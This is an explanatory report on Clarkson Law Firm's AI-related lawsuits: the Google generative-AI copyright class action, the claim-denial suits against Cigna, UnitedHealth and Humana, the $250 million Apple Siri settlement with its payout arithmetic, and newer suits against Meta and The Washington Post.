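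In September 2025 she dismissed the claims about ten of the 16 AI models the plaintiffs had sued over, because the complaint didn't connect the plaintiffs' works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She also dismissed every claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company. But the claims about Gemini, Google's flagship, survived, as did those about Bard, PaLM, LaMDA, GLaM and Imagen. The plaintiffs were probably happy with that, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee dismisses some infringement claims by visual creators on some models* (2025), which seems right.

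The plaintiffs asked for class certification in October. Google responded in November with a motion for sanctions, accusing them of trying to "smuggle" new classes into the case, according to Authors Alliance's *AI class action litigation update books where things stand in early 2026* (2026). Before the hearing, Lee told the plaintiffs to specify which classes they wanted. She also paused the exchange of evidence until she had decided. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Google Generative AI Litigation* described this as a possible good sign for Google.

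The hearing on 20 February 2026 lasted four hours. David Kramer, Google's lawyer, asked, "How do we know what works are covered?" and said the company kept no list of the individual works it had trained on. Lesley Weaver, for the plaintiffs, thought this made no sense, and argued that a company that wants to bake a better cake keeps track of the recipe. Courthouse News Service's *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026) also describes Kramer's attacks on individual plaintiffs, including his claim that Hope Larson didn't own the copyright in the cover of her graphic novel *Chiggers*.

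This is where the case differs most from the firm's candy suits. Everyone who bought Raisinets bought much the same product, whereas a book may belong to its author or its publisher, and the owner may already have given Google permission to use it. Google's terms for people who upload material to its services include broad licences, which Kramer argued let the company use that material to improve its products. Lee said the wording had "set me on my heels", but the licences still help Google because a court might have to check which works they cover. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reported that Lee wondered whether so many claims could be grouped into classes.

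She was also unhappy that the plaintiffs' lawyers had not discussed the new class definitions with Google first, as her standing orders required. She did not rule that day.

### Who is running the case now?

Eight months later she still hadn't decided whether to certify the class, and other copyright owners had grown impatient. Two publishers, Hachette and Cengage, had asked to join in January 2026, then withdrew and sued Google in New York. Google wants that case moved to California. The New York judge heard arguments on 8 October and reserved her decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026).

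Seven textbook authors have also asked to join the California case and lead their own subclass. The plaintiffs' lead lawyers replied on 19 October that textbook authors already belong to the proposed class for books, and that Lee should reject the request for now or wait until 60 days after she rules on certification. Google called the request "too little, too late". It added that the authors' points about textbooks support its argument that ownership and damages must be proved separately for each work, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026). The hearing on the request is scheduled for 6 January 2027.

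Lead counsel make the main decisions and usually have a strong claim on the fee. The *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025) identifies the Joseph Saveri Law Firm as interim co-lead counsel, and Saveri and Weaver spoke for the plaintiffs in February. Law360's *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* lists Clarkson Law Firm among the firms in the case but doesn't give its role. Clarkson's firm brought the earlier of the two suits, but other lawyers now seem to be running the combined case.

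## How has the firm challenged AI in health insurance and consumer products?

Clarkson Law Firm sued the health insurer Cigna on 24 July 2023, less than four weeks after it first sued OpenAI. It sued UnitedHealth in November and, according to the legal news site JD Supra, Humana on 12 December. In all three suits, the firm accuses the insurers of letting software turn down claims that doctors should have reviewed.

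Unlike most people in the OpenAI suit, these plaintiffs had a contract with the company they were suing. They said the insurers had promised in their policy documents that medical staff would make the decisions. The firm only had to argue that the insurers had broken that promise, without having to persuade a judge that people own their data.

### Did Cigna's doctors review the claims?

The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's tool, PxDx, flags treatments that don't match preset criteria, and that Cigna's doctors then reject the claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening a patient's file. As they describe it, PxDx is much simpler than a chatbot. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm". The label makes little difference to the case, which depends on whether a doctor made the decision.

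The complaint's most striking figures come from the news organisation ProPublica, which reported, citing documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong, since a doctor might need only a second to reject a test that a policy plainly excludes. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood the process.

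Cigna's policies said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The company argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that the policy's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." At that stage he had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, so Cigna can still try to show that its doctors did more than push the button.

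The ruling also badly damaged the plaintiffs' case. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the lead plaintiff, had sued after Cigna refused to pay for an ultrasound. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial comes with a particular letter, and that Cigna had not sent one to Kisting-Leung or two other plaintiffs. Their lawyers had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd found that PxDx had played no part in their denials and that they couldn't sue over it. Randall Rentsch, by contrast, had received a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016, so his UCL claim came too late.

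Drozd dismissed everyone's claim for unpaid benefits as well, because the complaint didn't identify the terms that covered their treatments. He gave the plaintiffs leave to amend. Two claims survived for some of them:

- **Breach of fiduciary duty.** A company that runs an employee health plan has to follow the plan's terms, and the plaintiffs say Cigna didn't.
- **The UCL claim.** A California statute says that only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The plaintiffs used the UCL to sue over a breach of that statute.

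Federal law overrides many state rules on employee health plans but makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance. Drozd held that California's rule about doctors fell within the exception. This part of the ruling may help other patients in California whatever happens to these plaintiffs.

By August 2026, only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as plaintiffs. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by then, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides asked the judge to set deadlines of 29 October for the plaintiffs' brief on class certification and March 2027 for the plaintiffs' final reply. The existing schedule puts the trial on 30 November 2027, more than four years after the firm filed the case.

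### A prediction of how long patients need care

nH Predict, the tool in the other two cases, affects people who have just left hospital. UnitedHealth and Humana sell Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the federal health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. After a serious illness or injury, these plans pay for care, often in a nursing home, for as long as it is medically necessary.

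*Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, describes the allegations against Humana. nH Predict compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients. The plaintiffs say that Humana uses the result to stop paying for care too early, and that it disciplines or fires employees who depart from that result. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, says she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal.

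According to the plaintiffs, patients who appeal get more than 90 percent of denials reversed, but only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. The reversal rate covers only appealed denials, so it is not the tool's overall error rate. If Humana denied 100,000 claims, about 200 patients would appeal and at least 180 would win. The other 99,800 denials might be wrong just as often, or the patients who appeal might have the strongest cases. The high reversal rate is still a reason to review the other denials, but only Humana has the records to do so.

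Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) says that the whole lawsuit has a "faulty premise" and that Humana decides claims solely on Medicare's criteria for nursing care. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict helps staff and families plan a patient's care and does not make coverage decisions.

Medicare law was at first a bigger obstacle than these denials. Patients normally have to complete a series of administrative appeals before they can sue. McKnight's, which covers the nursing-home industry, reported that Humana asked for dismissal because the plaintiffs had not done so. The Kentucky judge excused them because trying to complete the appeals would be pointless if, as they alleged, Humana paid most claims that got as far as an administrative law judge, so that nobody ever reached the last stage.

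Federal law also displaces state law on matters that Medicare regulates, which ended the claims under state insurance and competition statutes. The judge let the contract claims proceed because the court only had to decide whether Humana had broken its contract by using AI, not whether Medicare law allows insurers to use it. A Minnesota judge had taken the same approach to UnitedHealth in February 2025, because UnitedHealth's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. Both insurers still face claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and Humana also faces claims for fraud and unjust enrichment.

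The UnitedHealth case has moved faster. The company wanted to begin by exchanging only limited evidence about the named plaintiffs, but the court refused, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) connects the order to the contract theory, since the plaintiffs can't show that UnitedHealth broke its promise about clinicians without learning who or what made the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a 14 September deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence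 for class certification.

The Humana case was only at the planning stage in September 2025, and it seems not to have reached a ruling on certification since.

### What did the patients lose?

The obvious loss is the care that the insurers refused to pay for. To prove that loss, the lawyers would have to show from each patient's medical records that, for example, another two weeks in a nursing home were necessary. That would make a class action very difficult, and Medicare law would probably send the dispute back to the appeals process anyway.

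So the firm measures the loss in premiums. The plaintiffs say they paid for individual review by medical staff and received something cheaper. The firm's candy and cheese cases use the same theory, which is attractive because everyone in the class has suffered the same kind of loss. The proposed class for the contract claims against Humana includes people who never filed an insurance claim.

However, a partial refund of premiums may be far less than the bill for a month in a nursing home, so the patients hurt most by the denials could recover only a small part of their losses. The lawyers also have to work out how much less a plan is worth when software decides the claims. A similar calculation failed in the Kraft case, and this one could be harder because many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond the one for Medicare itself.

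Both insurers have seen the weakness in the plaintiffs' case. In the parties' *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), Humana argued that no method could calculate damages for the whole class. In 2026, UnitedHealth tried to add a "filed-rate" defence, which can block lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objects that UnitedHealth had known about the plaintiffs' "price premium" theory for months and should have acted sooner.

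### Apple's missing Siri features

The firm's case against Apple is even closer to its earlier work. In June 2024 Apple announced AI upgrades to its voice assistant, Siri, and began advertising them as part of its next iPhones. The phones went on sale that autumn without the upgrades, and in 2025 Apple said the new Siri would not arrive until 2026. Clarkson Law Firm filed *Landsheft v. Apple* on 19 March 2025. The plaintiffs argued that Apple had misled them into paying a premium for their phones, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026).

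The complaint relied on the UCL and the two other California consumer statutes that also apply to misleading candy boxes. The lawyers could compare the advertisements with the phones. They didn't have to explain how Siri works or predict what AI might do to society, as the firm had tried to do in its suit against OpenAI.

Clarkson Law Firm says it was the first to sue Apple on behalf of consumers in the matter. Seven similar suits joined the case. The firm shares credit for the result with two others, because the court put three lawyers in charge: Ryan Clarkson, Brian Danitz of Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, and Laurence King of Kaplan Fox & Kilsheimer.

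Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case in September 2025, arguing among other things that the plaintiffs had not shown they relied on any false statement. According to 9to5Mac, Apple agreed to settle in December, apparently before the judge ruled. The two sides signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) on 5 May. Apple agreed to pay $250 million and denied any wrongdoing. It told 9to5Mac that it had settled to "stay focused on doing what we do best".

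The plaintiffs' lawyers also had reasons to avoid a trial. Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* (2026) quotes them on risks including the many channels Apple had used for its marketing and uncertainty about when the features would appear. If buyers had seen different advertisements, or none, Apple could have argued that they didn't belong in one class. It could also have argued, as Kraft did, that it charged nothing extra for the promised features.

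Judge Noël Wise gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. She overruled objectors who argued that some class members were entitled to more, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026). She has not yet given final approval. Claims close on 21 December, and *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that no payments will go out before 2027.

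### How far does $250 million go?

Mealey's reports estimated lawyers' fees of $70 million, or 28 percent of the fund. That share is slightly larger than the firm received in the Ferrara candy case and smaller than in the Celsius case. Eight firms worked for the plaintiffs, and the three lead lawyers will decide how to divide whatever fees the judge awards.

After fees, about $180 million would remain. Up to $5.4 million for administration and up to $2,000 for each of the 65 named plaintiffs would also come out of the fund, leaving enough to pay the standard $25 for about seven million phones. The Next Web estimates that roughly 36 million people in the United States bought one of the eligible models, so the fund could pay the standard amount to about one in five of them.

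Everyone gets less than $25 if people claim for more than seven million phones, and more than $25, up to $95, if they claim for fewer.

| Phones claimed | Payment for each phone |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $95, with about $79 million left over |
| 3 million | About $58 |
| 7 million | About $25 |
| 36 million | Under $5 |

Apple can't take back any leftover money. The two sides would discuss how to distribute it. If they couldn't practically give it to buyers, they would propose an outside organisation to receive it, subject to the judge's approval.

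Lake reports that in November the class lawyers expected payments of at least $61 a phone unless claims rose sharply. Payments of that size imply claims for no more than about 2.9 million phones, or 8 percent of the total. To claim, buyers need only identify their phone and confirm that they expected a new Siri feature and didn't get it. Most will probably still receive nothing, and those who haven't opted out will lose the right to sue Apple over the missing features.

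Sixty dollars is a high payment by the standards of the firm's consumer cases, slightly more than the $50 for each Dennis Gross skincare product. But the settlement does less than the Ferrara deal to change what the company sells. In it, Apple "anticipates" delivering more Siri features in free updates but does not promise to do so.

### Is it the largest advertising settlement in history?

Clarkson has described it that way, but it isn't if the category includes cases brought by regulators. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion over diesel cars it had rigged to pass emissions tests. The deal resolved a US Federal Trade Commission charge that Volkswagen had deceived buyers by advertising the cars as clean.

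Clarkson could answer that the Volkswagen case was mainly about pollution and the rigged tests, whereas Apple's was about advertising alone. The record would then depend on a narrow definition, as some of the firm's earlier records did. The settlement may well be the largest over the advertising of AI features, but there have been few such settlements so far. In the firm's announcement, Clarkson used the safer word "historic".

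### Meta's glasses and The Washington Post's prices

In 2026 the firm also sued over Meta's AI glasses. People who bought the glasses are in much the same position as the iPhone buyers. If Meta misdescribed the product, they can ask for part of the price back without showing any other harm. Bystanders recorded by the glasses bought nothing, so they would need the kind of privacy claim that the firm brought without success against OpenAI.

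Another 2026 suit concerns The Washington Post's pricing. If some readers paid more than others for the same subscription, their loss is easier to calculate than an iPhone buyer's, because the lawyers can subtract one price from the other. But businesses can often legally charge customers different prices, so the firm would still have to show that the newspaper misled its subscribers or broke a specific rule.
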